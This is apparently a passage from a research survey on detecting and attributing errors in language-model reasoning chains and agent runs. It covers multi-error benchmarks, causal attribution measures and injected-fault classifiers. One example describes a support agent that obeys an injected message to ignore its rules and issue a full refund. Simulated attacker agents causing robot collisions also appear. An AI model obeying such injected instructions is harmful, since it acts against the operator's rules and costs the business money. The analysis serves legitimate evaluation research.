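*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), by contrast, recorded where models made their own first error in planning tasks and found that models choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors. A method that looked ahead before choosing recovered from errors at every position. An early wrong move in a plan can make the goal unreachable, whereas a model solving a word problem can still return to the original numbers. The comparison is less controlled than an injection experiment, because models may make early errors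 mainly on problems that are too hard for them anyway.

Long runs are also harder to check afterwards. On the longest quarter of the agent runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error than they were across all runs. Their accuracy at judging individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points. These drops reflect how well models check finished runs, and could occur even if the agent's error rate never rose. If the error rate does rise as well, the runs with the most errors are also those in which a checker is least likely to find the first one.

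## Benchmarks that inject several errors: MedPRMBench, CoSPlan and ParaRecover

One mistake can make the next more likely, so a checker used in practice will often read chains with several errors. A few benchmarks inject more than one error into a chain, which lets researchers compare the results with what a single-error score would predict. But most of these injected errors have no connection beyond being in the same chain, and researchers can learn little from the scores about whether one error makes another harder to find.

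### What a single-error score predicts

Suppose a checker finds 80% of injected errors when each chain contains one. The simplest prediction for chains with more errors is that it finds each error independently with probability 0.8. It would then find all n errors with probability 0.8ⁿ and at least one with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ.

| Errors in the chain | All found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|
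| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | over 99.9% |

A chain with more errors is therefore easier to flag as faulty, which helps a company that discards every suspicious answer. It is also harder to correct completely, which is a problem for a company that wants to repair its answers. The average share of errors found stays at 80% regardless of how many errors the chain contains, so a score based on that share would not change.

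Results can differ from this baseline even if the errors don't affect each other. Suppose the checker finds every error in half of the chains and 60% of errors in the other half. It still finds 80% on average, but it finds all three errors in 61% of chains rather than 51%, because some chains are easier. To show that error B hides error A, researchers have to compare how often the checker finds A in the same chain with and without B.

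### How MedPRMBench combines errors

*MedPRMBench*, the medical benchmark by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, has 14 types of error, such as a fabricated test result, a skipped safety check or a wrong dose. The team built its faulty chains in four steps:

1. They selected one to three types of error that suited the question.
2. For each type, a language model wrote a separate version of the correct chain with that error in it.
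3. A model then merged two or three of these versions into one coherent chain, called a composite. The selection favoured errors of different categories and severity, located in different steps.
4. A program compared each faulty chain with the original and marked every changed or added step as wrong.

Then 86 physicians, all working at hospitals in China's highest tier, reviewed almost 15,000 candidates. A second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6% of the records and made corrections in 17.1%. The reviewers also found mistakes in 12.2% of the original chains, which were supposed to be correct.

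Two physicians independently labelled 1,000 of the candidates and agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Both started from the same proposed labels, which probably raised their agreement. A physician's correction took effect only if at least two of three language models supported it, and the team dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections lacked that support. These candidates, like the solutions that ProcessBench discarded, may include some of the chains with the most entangled errors.

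The review improved the labels. When the team trained a process reward model on unreviewed chains instead, the share of wrong steps it found fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of clean chains with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

The finished chains have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong, a higher share than in PRMBench. The wrong steps are not all separate mistakes, because some rely on earlier errors. In one chain, step 5 invents a result for AFP, a tumour marker, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, though the chain still ends on the correct diagnosis. The number of error types is not a reliable count of separate mistakes either. An average chain contains about 3.2 types according to the published totals, although the merging step allowed no more than three. The physicians' corrections presumably added some.

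### First errors and later errors

The main scores pool single-error chains with composites. They measure how well a checker identifies wrong steps and first errors, not how often it finds every error in a chain, so they can't be compared directly with the 51% in the baseline. They do allow a rough comparison between the first wrong step and later ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found 41.5% of wrong steps, or about 1.37 per chain. It found the first wrong step in 67.8% of chains, which accounts for 0.68 of the 1.37. The remaining 0.69 came from the other 2.3 wrong steps per chain, so it found about 30% of those. The last column below gives the same estimate for other checkers.

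| Checker | PRMScore | All wrong steps found | First wrong step found | Later wrong steps found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 92.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% | 83.0% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 41.5% | 67.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 59.3 | 39.4% | 14.2% | 50% |

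Gemini's figures are consistent with two explanations. The first error may mask the rest, for example because the model checks less carefully once it has found a problem, or the model may accept later steps because they follow validly from the first error. The labels do not distinguish the two. The DeepSeek model found far more of the later errors than of the first errors, and Claude Opus 4.5 found both about equally often, so later errors are not harder for every checker.

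The trained reward model departs from independence in another way. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the correct steps in faulty chains. At that rate, about 34% of clean chains, which average 8.4 steps, would contain at least one false alarm, but only 2.0% did. The model is therefore much more likely to flag a correct step when the chain contains an error. Some of these flags may be reasonable, because a step can rely on a wrong one even if its own wording hasn't changed. Or the model may have learned from its training pairs to recognise altered chains, and so flag more of the steps in them.

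As on PRMBench, a model with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. QwQ-32B found 85.7% of wrong steps, more than any other model in the table, but it accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same chains.

### Coexisting and interacting errors

Zheng, Wang and colleagues created composites "to represent interacting failures". However, two injected errors can coexist without interacting, so that each has the same effect and is as easy to find as it would be alone. The way the team merged errors makes this more likely. They avoided selecting errors in the same step, and the model that merged the errors had to preserve the character of each one and resolve conflicts, such as one change altering the context on which another depends. Such conflicts are one of the main ways in which errors interact.

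In the tank problem, error A changes the result of step 1 to 190 litres, and error B changes step 2 to 180 + 20 = 200. Copying both altered steps into one chain would make step 2 start from 180 after step 1 gave 190, so the merging model has to write 190 + 20 = 210 to keep the chain coherent. The two errors then cancel, but only by accident, because the procedure does not check for cancellation, masking or joint necessity.

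Comparing the text with the original also gives odd labels when errors cancel. With A alone, all three steps differ from the original, so the program marks all three as wrong. With A and B, step 3 is again 210 ÷ 6 = 35, as in the original, so the program marks only two steps as wrong, even though the chain has one more root error. Physicians could correct such labels, but the number of wrong steps is a poor measure of how many mistakes a chain contains.

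The construction did produce the material to test how errors interact. For many questions, the team had separate versions with one error each and a composite with two or three of those errors. A language model also worked out which answer each version led to. These records could be used to check whether an answer goes wrong only when both errors are present, or only when one of them is missing. Running a checker on all the versions would show whether it misses an error more often when other errors are present. But the released benchmark keeps only one faulty chain per question.

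Single errors are difficult to compare with composites across different questions because chains with only one type of error can be rare. Of the 1,487 training chains that contain a contradiction, only 9 contain no other type of error. A reward model trained without any of the 1,487 chains found 2.6 percentage points more of the contradictions in the test set than one trained on an equally large set that kept nearly all of them. The team could not tell whether the other errors in those chains caused the difference.

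Many of the injected errors may also be recognisable without the question or the rest of the chain. A simple classifier given only the words of a single step ranked a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one, matched for length and position, 75.2% of the time. Replacing each question with an unrelated one changed only 3.3% of the trained reward model's verdicts on individual steps. If a checker can recognise an error from the step alone, other errors in the chain are unlikely to make it harder to detect.

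All the errors are injected, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that natural clinical errors may be distributed differently. They propose having physicians label errors that models made on their own, to test whether scores on injected errors predict how well a checker finds natural ones.

### A score that does not count errors

*CoSPlan* (Grover, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of planning puzzle to test models that read images. In the maze puzzle, the model sees the start, the goal and a few moves already made, one of which is illegal. The illegal move might go diagonally, enter a blocked cell or leave the maze. The main benchmark has exactly one error per sequence, a restriction the team calls "somewhat artificial".

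A further maze experiment reportedly varied the number of errors, and one model's score fell from 50.1 with one error to 31.3 with seven. Whether this drop is large or small depends on what the score counts, and the benchmark has two scores:

- Error Detection is the share of puzzles in which the model picks out the wrong move from those already made.
- Step Completion is the share in which it chooses the right continuation from five options. The right one undoes the error and reaches the goal, while one of the others reaches the goal without undoing it.

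The 50.1 matches the Step Completion score of the open model Intern-VLM 3 in the main maze results, when it first described each image as a list of objects and positions. The drop is therefore probably in how often the model chose the right continuation, not in how many errors it found. The formula 0.8ⁿ does not apply to such a score. Guessing gives 20% regardless of the number of errors, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 30 points to 11.

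A model can also choose the right continuation without identifying the error. With the same method, Intern-VLM 3 identified the wrong move in only 35.1% of mazes, compared with 26.1% for guessing. The gap between solving puzzles and detecting errors was smaller for more capable models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on Step Completion and 67.8% on Error Detection.

Adding errors probably also lengthened the history of moves. The mazes in the main benchmark start with an average of two moves already made, while seven wrong moves need a history of at least seven. In the one-error puzzles, models did better with longer histories. Grover and colleagues suggest this is because a longer history leaves the model with fewer moves to work out, but seven wrong moves would hardly bring it closer to the goal.

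Benchmarks rarely include interacting errors, and a design choice by Grover and colleagues illustrates why. They left errors out of a puzzle in which the model reassembles a picture by swapping its pieces. One wrong swap would have made later swaps wrong too, so the sequence would no longer have contained just one error.

### Recent errors and accumulated errors in agent runs

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) comes closest to comparing single errors with multiple errors under the same scoring. The benchmark covers agents that can call several tools in parallel. The model receives a task, the previous plan and the results of the latest tool calls, and has to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. For example, the previous plan may give a tool an invalid date, or run two subtasks at the same time even though one needs the other's result.

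The 10,626 cases fall into two levels. In Level 1, the error occurred in the previous round. In Level 2, an earlier error remained uncorrected in later rounds, or later rounds added new errors. All Level 2 cases have errors in the first two rounds, and 42% also have one in a third round.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from real agent runs | 1,421 | 1,391 |
| Cases with injected errors | 2,612 | 5,202 |
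| Share from real runs | 35% | 21% |

For the injected cases in Level 2, Guan and colleagues added errors of random types to later steps of runs that were already faulty. The type of the new error doesn't depend on the old one, so these errors mostly coexist without interacting, although some will interact by chance. The real runs are more likely to contain errors that led to others. The published scores pool injected and real runs, so they don't separate the effect of accumulated errors from the effect of a changing mix of the two.

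The score averages 15 items on the soundness of the new plan, the diagnosis of the error and the efficiency of the repair. The table shows this average for eight of the models, and its last two columns show scores for the diagnosis items alone.

| Model | Level 1, all items | Level 2, all items | Level 1, diagnosis | Level 2, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
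| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 68.3 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5 | 56.6 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.8 | 45.6 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 40.4 |

Every model scored lower on Level 2, but the ranking hardly changed. The full results cover 16 models, one of them in two modes. The top six entries are the same in both levels, and no entry moves by more than two places. The rank correlation is 0.99 for the whole score and 0.98 for diagnosis alone. Someone choosing among these models would have made almost the same choice by testing on recent single-round errors as by testing on accumulated ones.

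The size of the drop from Level 1 to Level 2 is harder to predict. GPT-5.2 lost 1.0 point, while GPT-4o lost 6.7. Guan and colleagues compare GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V4-flash in detail and conclude that models with stronger reasoning cope better with errors from several rounds. The full results only partly support this. Qwen3-32B scored below GPT-4o on Level 1 but lost only 1.2 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash scored well above GPT-4o and lost 3.9.

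The high correlation is good evidence that the number and age of errors barely affect the ranking when the test otherwise stays the same. It is weaker evidence about how models would rank in actual use, because most errors in both levels are injected, and all of them are in a plan or tool output supplied in the prompt rather than in text the model has just written. The two levels also share a source of tasks, scoring items and a judge, which tends to keep the ranking stable. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, scored 13 of the 15 items and gave the same score as people in 81% of checks. With GPT-4o as the judge, five of the models received similar scores, and only closely matched leaders changed places.

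Eventual task success is a much less sensitive measure. All the models completed at least 88% of tasks at both levels, and GPT-4o's rate fell only from 92.2% to 91.5%. The agents had up to 40 rounds, so they could often make up for a bad diagnosis by trying again.

In one run, a tool returned nothing because a parameter had the wrong type. The agent wrongly attributed the failure to an earlier subtask and restarted the whole workflow, which led to further errors. It needed 18 rounds for a task that takes 6, but a final score would still count the run as a success.

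## Which error caused the failure when errors interact

To repair a failed run, a developer has to decide which error to fix. The usual guide is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an error is decisive if correcting it alone would have turned the failure into a success. This test normally gives a clear answer when a run contains one error, but when there are two, both or neither may pass.

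### The but-for test with two errors

The table shows how a run ends when someone corrects neither error, one of them or both.

| Corrected | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Cancellation | Carrying forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Earlier error only | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Later error only | Success | Failure | Failure | Success or failure |
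| Both | Success | Success | Success | Success |

When a failure requires two errors, both count as decisive because correcting either one would have prevented it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out who was responsible when a group of robots and AI agents causes harm. In one of its simulated accidents, a robot hits a person because it was following an order to move and a supervising agent failed to send the halt command its duties required. Either cancelling the order or sending the halt command would have prevented the accident. The usual convention of choosing the earliest decisive step would select the order to move, although that order broke no rule.

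When a failure is overdetermined, removing either error alone doesn't prevent it, so neither error passes the counterfactual test. In another of the simulated accidents, two planning agents each tell a robot to speed up, and either command is enough to cause a collision.

When errors cancel out, the final answer is correct, so there is no failure to attribute. As in the tank problem, correcting only one of the errors makes the answer wrong, so a repair tool that judges each change by the final result would reject a valid correction. Benchmarks that collect only failed runs leave out these cases.

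When an error carries forward, correcting the root error would prevent the failure, and correcting a later step might too. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Either reversing the decision or blocking the call would have prevented the refund. Shah argues that blaming the call is a mistake because it only carried out the decision, and the earliest-step rule also selects the decision here. Correcting a later step doesn't prevent the failure if the error also reaches the outcome by another route, for example when a model uses a wrong number twice and someone corrects only one use.

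A step can pass the test without containing an error. Du and Chen simulated an attacker that sends a dangerous command only if it sees a harmless message from another agent. Without that message there would have been no accident, so the message passes the test. In a second kind of attack, the expected plan would have sent two robots through a corridor, where either one alone would have caused a collision. The attacker holds its own robot back, so the collision depends entirely on the innocent agent's robot. The innocent agent behaves the same way whether or not the attacker holds back, so whether a step is decisive can depend on what other agents do. Across 600 simulated incidents of these two kinds, the innocent agent was a but-for cause every time.

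### Dividing responsibility between errors

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives each error a share instead of a yes or no. Start with a correct run, add the errors one at a time, and record how much each one changes the outcome. An error's share is its average change over all possible orders. With failure counted as 1 and success as 0, two errors have two orders:

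| Order | Joint necessity | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier error, then later error | Earlier adds 0, later adds 1 | Earlier adds 1, later adds 0 |
| Later error, then earlier error | Later adds 0, earlier adds 1 | Later adds 1, earlier adds 0 |
| Average | ½ each | ½ each |

The shares always add up to the total effect of the errors, which prevents double counting. But each error gets half under both joint necessity, where repairing one error prevents the failure, and overdetermination, where both need repair. You therefore can't tell from the shares alone which case applies.

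When two errors cancel each other out, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Each error's share, averaged over both orders, is therefore 0, the same as for an error that never affects the outcome.

Du and Chen use a different measure, degree of responsibility, which they take from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. In simple cases like these, an error's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of corrections that includes correcting that error, would have prevented the failure and contains no superfluous correction. Each error gets 1 under joint necessity, because correcting it alone is enough, and ½ under overdetermination, because both errors have to be corrected.

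These degrees need not add up to 1, and the developer can use them to work out how many repairs to make. However, they don't distinguish several errors that were jointly necessary for the failure from one error that was carried forward. If one agent introduces a mistake and others pass it on unchanged, every agent in the chain gets a degree of 1. Du and Chen therefore add a label for agents that only relay what they received.

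Tort law also has a yes-or-no test for overdetermined harm. A condition passes if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Under overdetermination, both errors pass because each is sufficient by itself, so this test identifies causes that the but-for test misses. Both errors also pass under joint necessity, so the test, like the Shapley value, doesn't show how many repairs the run needs.

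### Redrawing a step also redraws the later ones

All these measures depend on how runs would have ended if some steps had been different, which researchers can test by replay. In Shah's version, the same model produces the chosen step again and continues from there, so the method doesn't require a correct step. Repeating the replay many times shows how often the run still fails.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose a run has three steps and fails exactly when step 2 goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. In a failed run, redrawing from step 1 gives the model a new attempt at step 2, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Redrawing from step 2 has the same effect, so step 1 looks as important as step 2 even though it has no influence on the outcome.

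To deal with this, Shah selects the latest step where redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. In the example, redrawing step 3 changes nothing, so the rule correctly selects step 2. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point where redrawing can still prevent the failure.

The rule gives less simple results when two errors interact. Suppose two steps each have an independent 30% chance of going wrong when the model resamples them, and both went wrong in the failed run.

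| Redraw from | Failures under joint necessity | Failures under overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier error | 9% | 51% |
| Later error | 30% | 100% |
| A step after both | 100% | 100% |

Under joint necessity, Shah's rule selects the later error, while the earliest-step convention selects the earlier one. Both errors are but-for causes, so two attribution tools could disagree even if both worked as intended. Under overdetermination, Shah's rule selects the earlier error, although correcting only that error would not help. Redrawing from that step succeeds only when the new run avoids both errors. The selected step is therefore a sensible place to restart, but the later error also needs fixing.

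For interacting errors, Shah also estimates Shapley values by comparing failure rates across combinations in which each step either keeps its original action or gets a new draw. Shah's main test uses a synthetic model with a planted interaction, in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The correct total effect in this model is 0.91, which Shah writes as 1 − q². If q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, it must be 0.3, as in the table.

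The exact share of each step then follows from the two possible orders:

1. If the step comes first, keeping its error raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, a change of 0.21.
2. If it comes second, keeping its error raises the rate from 30% to 100%, a change of 0.70.
3. The average is 0.455.

Shah estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and near zero for a third, irrelevant step. The single-step method overcounted on the same run. Based on the table, its two effects would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to much more than the true total.

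Under overdetermination, the exact shares would still be equal but smaller, at 0.245 each, because many redrawn runs fail anyway. The single-step results would help distinguish the two cases, because redrawing only the later error rescues many runs under joint necessity and none under overdetermination.

The test shows that the method can recover a known interaction, but Shah validated it only on synthetic models. In a real run, keeping one step while redrawing another can produce a history that makes no sense. For example, the support agent may now decide to refuse the refund while the method keeps its original call to the refund tool. A run with 35 steps also has more than 34 billion combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah samples random orders and reports the uncertainty. Language models may give different outputs when rerun with the same settings, so Shah measures how often a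 replayed action matches the original.

### When a missed error counts as a second cause

Attribution also depends on what counts as an error. Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. They ran three sets of 480 cases with injected faults. They expected that when a case had only one fault, very few failures would have joint causes.

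The erring solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 138 of 145 failures (95.2%). The counts were 56 of 57 in the first set, 43 of 47 in the second and 39 of 41 in the third. The paper gives the range as 95–98%, but 43 of 47 is 91.5%.

This result depends largely on the job Du and Chen gave the aggregator, which was to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule. Suppose the rule is to choose the majority answer. If one solver is wrong and the aggregator passes on that solver's answer, correcting either error would have prevented the failure. If the aggregator's job had been only to forward that solver's answer, the same events would contain one error. The high percentage therefore reflects how Du and Chen assigned responsibilities and isn't an estimate of how often models' errors interact.

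Du and Chen also measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the intended one, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Audita scored 0.170 with the duties and 0.408 without them. A method that tests one change at a time also scored 0.408, so Audita's more elaborate causal analysis gave no advantage here without the duties. When they changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts fixed, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

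The comparison favours Audita because the intended answers use the same idea of duty. Even so, Shapley values came fairly close to Audita, with a score of 0.223, and did better on the smallest model tested. A language model asked to name the culprit did worse, scoring 0.589, partly because a single name cannot express shared responsibility.

The same question arises within a single reasoning chain. If a model writes a wrong step and then a check that approves it, the check can count as a second error or as a failure to notice the first. Correcting either the step or the check would probably have led to the right answer. Reasoning models check their work many times, so if every check that missed a mistake counted as an error, almost all of their failures would count as jointly caused. This classification may still be useful to developers, because improving the check can be easier than preventing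 the original mistake.

Du and Chen found a similar pattern in Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. In 58.7% of the runs, an agent whose role involved checking or coordination stayed silent when the decisive error occurred and was not blamed. They inferred these roles from the agents' names, and they couldn't rerun the recorded failures to see whether speaking up would have helped. The figure therefore shows only how often there might have been a second cause.

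Some interactions are impossible to identify from a transcript alone. Du and Chen created pairs of accidents with identical records. In one version, both dangerous commands reached the robot. In the other, a lock stopped the second command from having any effect. The second command shares responsibility only in the first version, but a method that reads only the record has to give the same verdict for both.

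Language models also tend to name a culprit when there isn't one. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents that no agent had caused, and the models they used as judges named an agent every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Audita named none, and it gave the intended answer for every other type of simulated accident. But the team had worked out those answers with separate code from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the match confirms that the calculation works without showing that the definition is right.

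Overdetermination may be less common in practice than joint necessity. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, and in every accident with several failures, each failure was necessary. They still included overdetermined cases in their benchmark because legal and philosophical work discusses them. But industrial robots usually have several layers of protection, so an accident often requires more than one failure. A reasoning chain may have no such protection, so the proportions could be quite different.

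### Errors in real runs and false flags

Real agent runs often contain enough errors for these problems to matter. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 100 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 and found 391 errors. For each run, they drew a causal error graph, which links the errors to one another and to the failure.

| Type of task | Runs | Mean errors per run |
|---|---|---|
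| Customer service (Tau2Bench) | 36 | 2.0 |
| Programming (SWE-bench) | 35 | 3.9 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 29 | 6.2 |
| All | 100 | 3.9 |

The overall mean is close to the TRAIL collection's average of about four errors. The overall mean includes 15 runs in which the annotators could not identify any error from the record. The other 85 runs averaged 4.6 errors.

Most of the errors were also linked to other errors. Yang and colleagues classified 130 as roots and 155 as consequences of earlier errors. The remaining 106 were in links where one error worsened another's effect. If these labels are right, real errors are much more closely connected than the mostly independent ones that benchmark designers inject.

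The labels for individual links are less reliable than the error counts. One AI agent drafted each graph and revised it after a separate review, then two others criticised it until neither objected. Eight human experts made their own graphs for comparison. On scales from 0 to 100, agreement was 76.3 for the errors, allowing for differences in wording, but only 20.1 for exact causal links between errors. The process discarded 50 of the original 150 runs because the two critics did not both accept a graph, so, as in ProcessBench, some of the cases with the most entangled errors may be missing.

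Yang and colleagues also rated how much correcting each error alone would help. Only 13 of the 391 errors (3.3%) got a high rating. The ratings come from a formula applied to the graph, and nobody reran the tasks with a single error corrected, so the low share may not mean that few errors are decisive. The published formula can also give misleading results. If a run contains only one error, that error can score at most 0.32 out of 1, which falls in the lowest category, even though it is the only error to correct.

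A small repair experiment gave no clear evidence that the ratings help. Yang and colleagues retried the failed tasks with different hints. On programming, 6 of 35 attempts succeeded when the hint described all the errors, 3 when it described only those rated high or medium, and 5 when it contained no diagnosis. On web research, 5 of 29 attempts succeeded with either kind of error hint, and 2 without a diagnosis. The differences are too small for firm conclusions, but they give no reason to focus only on the higher-rated errors when several may need correcting.

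An automatic checker can also make a reasoning chain look as if it contains connected errors when it doesn't. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen and colleagues tested a tool that works out which earlier statements each step relies on, then checks facts against web sources and logic with a formal solver. They used 13 long reasoning chains with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the tool found 80.1% of the errors in a chain, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct.

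Of all false flags, 44.48% had spread from one step to another. The tool wrongly rejected a few important early steps and then rejected many later ones that depended on them. In two chains, the tool found every real error, but only 8% and 5% of its flags were correct. A simple prompt that asked GPT-5 about each sentence missed some errors in these two chains, but 36% and 56% of its flags were correct.

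These false flags look just like an error that carries forward. Someone who applies the earliest-step rule will blame the first flagged step, even if it was correct, and may miss a real error later on. Chen and colleagues display the links between steps so that a user can trace a group of flags back to its source and check that step first. If it is correct, the user can dismiss many of the later flags too.

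In one session, a mathematics student started from a wrong final answer and traced the links back to a subtraction error. The model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit. The links showed that the answer depended on this step, but not whether correcting the step would have fixed the answer, because another error might still have made it wrong.

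## Failure attribution benchmarks: injected faults, natural failures and replay

An agent run can be dozens of steps long, and a failed check at the end doesn't show where the run went wrong. In attribution benchmarks, a judge, usually a language model, reads the record of a failed run and has to name the step or agent responsible.

Some of these benchmarks contain failures that researchers caused by injecting an error, others contain failures that agents produced on their own, and AFTraj contains both. In most of them, the task is to identify the earliest decisive error. *ReCast* points out that labelling that step does not imply that the other steps are free of errors. A run with four mistakes therefore gets the same kind of label as a run with one.

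### Who&When and Who&When Pro

Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The failures are natural, and people read each run to label the step responsible. A program assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. People designed the teams in the other 58, which average about 52 steps.

The best methods in the original paper named the correct step in about 25% of the shorter runs and 9% of the longer ones. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif compared these results with rules that ignore the run's content. Always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the shorter runs, and always naming the last step is right in 12% of the longer ones. Later systems do better. RAFFLES, for example, reached 52% on the shorter runs and 28% on the longer ones.

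Who&When Pro (2026) is much larger, with 12,326 runs from agents that work with text or video. Each run originally succeeded, and the team made it fail by injecting one error. Xu and Gao explain that the team adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at the chosen step, telling it to make a certain kind of mistake, and then lets the run continue. In one household game, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk. At the injected step, it argues that a CD is a similar small device and picks one up instead.

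An advantage of injection is that its labels have a causal basis. The original action led to success and the altered one led to failure, so the altered step passes the but-for test from the previous section. Injection also supplies thousands of labels, including labels for kinds of failure that are rare in natural collections.

However, the procedure limits which failures the benchmark can contain. Restoring one action always rescues the run, so the benchmark can't contain overdetermined failures, in which either of two errors would be enough to make the run fail. Keeping only the injections that make a run fail also excludes errors that the agent repairs, and errors that would do harm only in combination with another error that the agent didn't make. The agent may still make new mistakes after the injected one, but the benchmark doesn't label them separately.

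### Cues that reveal the injected step

A judge should find a faulty step by comparing it with the rest of the run. In October 2026, Xu and Gao tested whether this comparison is necessary on Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier to score each step using only the words in that step, and took the highest-scoring step as the faulty one. They tested the classifier on tasks that were not in its training data.

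Only two of the eight text systems in Who&When Pro record the agents' reasoning. On ALFAgent, the household game, the classifier found the injected step in all 311 runs. On smolagents, it found the step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the step in 58.8% of ALFAgent runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did about as well.

One of the 311 errors shows why this is suspicious. At step 7, the agent notes that a drawer is empty and that it should keep looking for a book. At step 8, it claims that the book "has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. A careful reader would notice that this contradicts step 7, but the classifier picks step 8 without seeing step 7. The words it relies on most include "already" and "now".

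The wording of some injected steps almost gives the error away. Of the 53 errors in which the agent was supposed to get stuck in a loop, 46 begin with the words "Repetitive loop". Similarly, when Wu and colleagues prompted a model to make mistakes, its output often acknowledged them. But the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after Xu and Gao deleted "Repetitive loop" and similar phrases. They can't tell whether the remaining signal is a trace of the injection or whether the mistakes are plain enough for a reader to see from the step alone.

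ALFAgent has another cue unrelated to the mistake itself. The agent stops recording its reasoning when the run resumes after the injection, so in 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step is the last one with any reasoning. A rule can find that step without using the content of the text.

To check whether judges exploit this, Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

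| Judge | Original runs | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The pairs of figures come from two training runs. The trained judges had mostly learned where the reasoning stopped, which wasn't apparent from their near-perfect scores. The general models lost at most 9 points, so their scores don't depend much on the stopping point. They don't depend on the announcements either. GPT-4.1 found only 8 of the 53 loop errors, compared with 175 of the 257 others. A judge may mistake a statement that the agent is repeating itself for the agent noticing a problem, although Xu and Gao don't test this.

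In most of the other systems, the position of the error is predictable. A rule that always names the last step in some systems and the second-to-last in others is right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs. On the video runs, always naming the last step is right 63.3% of the time on average, while GPT-4.1 scores 59.8%.

The team behind *CatchBench* had similar trouble with its own injected errors. It set five conditions for accepting them as evidence:

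1. The error corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A detector that knows only how the errors were made can't find them easily.
3. Runs with and without an injected error are otherwise statistically similar.
4. The labels do not depend on any detector.
5. People have confirmed that the errors are real faults.

*CatchBench* includes two sets of injected errors, and neither met all five conditions. In the first, the injection changed which earlier event a step depended on, which left a mark that a simple rule could find every time. The second set avoided this mark, but the team could not establish whether it met the first three conditions. Nobody had yet validated either set by hand. The benchmark therefore uses both sets only to study how detectors work, and uses natural failures from Who&When to compare how well detectors locate faulty steps.

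### Injected and natural failures in one test

AFTraj allows the most direct comparison in this area because it tests the same methods on injected and natural failures under the same rules. Its official test has 108 failures with an injected error and 55 natural ones. A method reads each run one turn at a time. After each turn, it either reports no error so far or identifies the faulty turn, and only its first alarm counts.

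Xu and Gao ran six methods. Four are general language models, and two are classifiers trained on runs from other tasks. One classifier takes only the text of the current turn as input, and the other, the probe, uses the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while that model processes the run so far.

| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
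| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |

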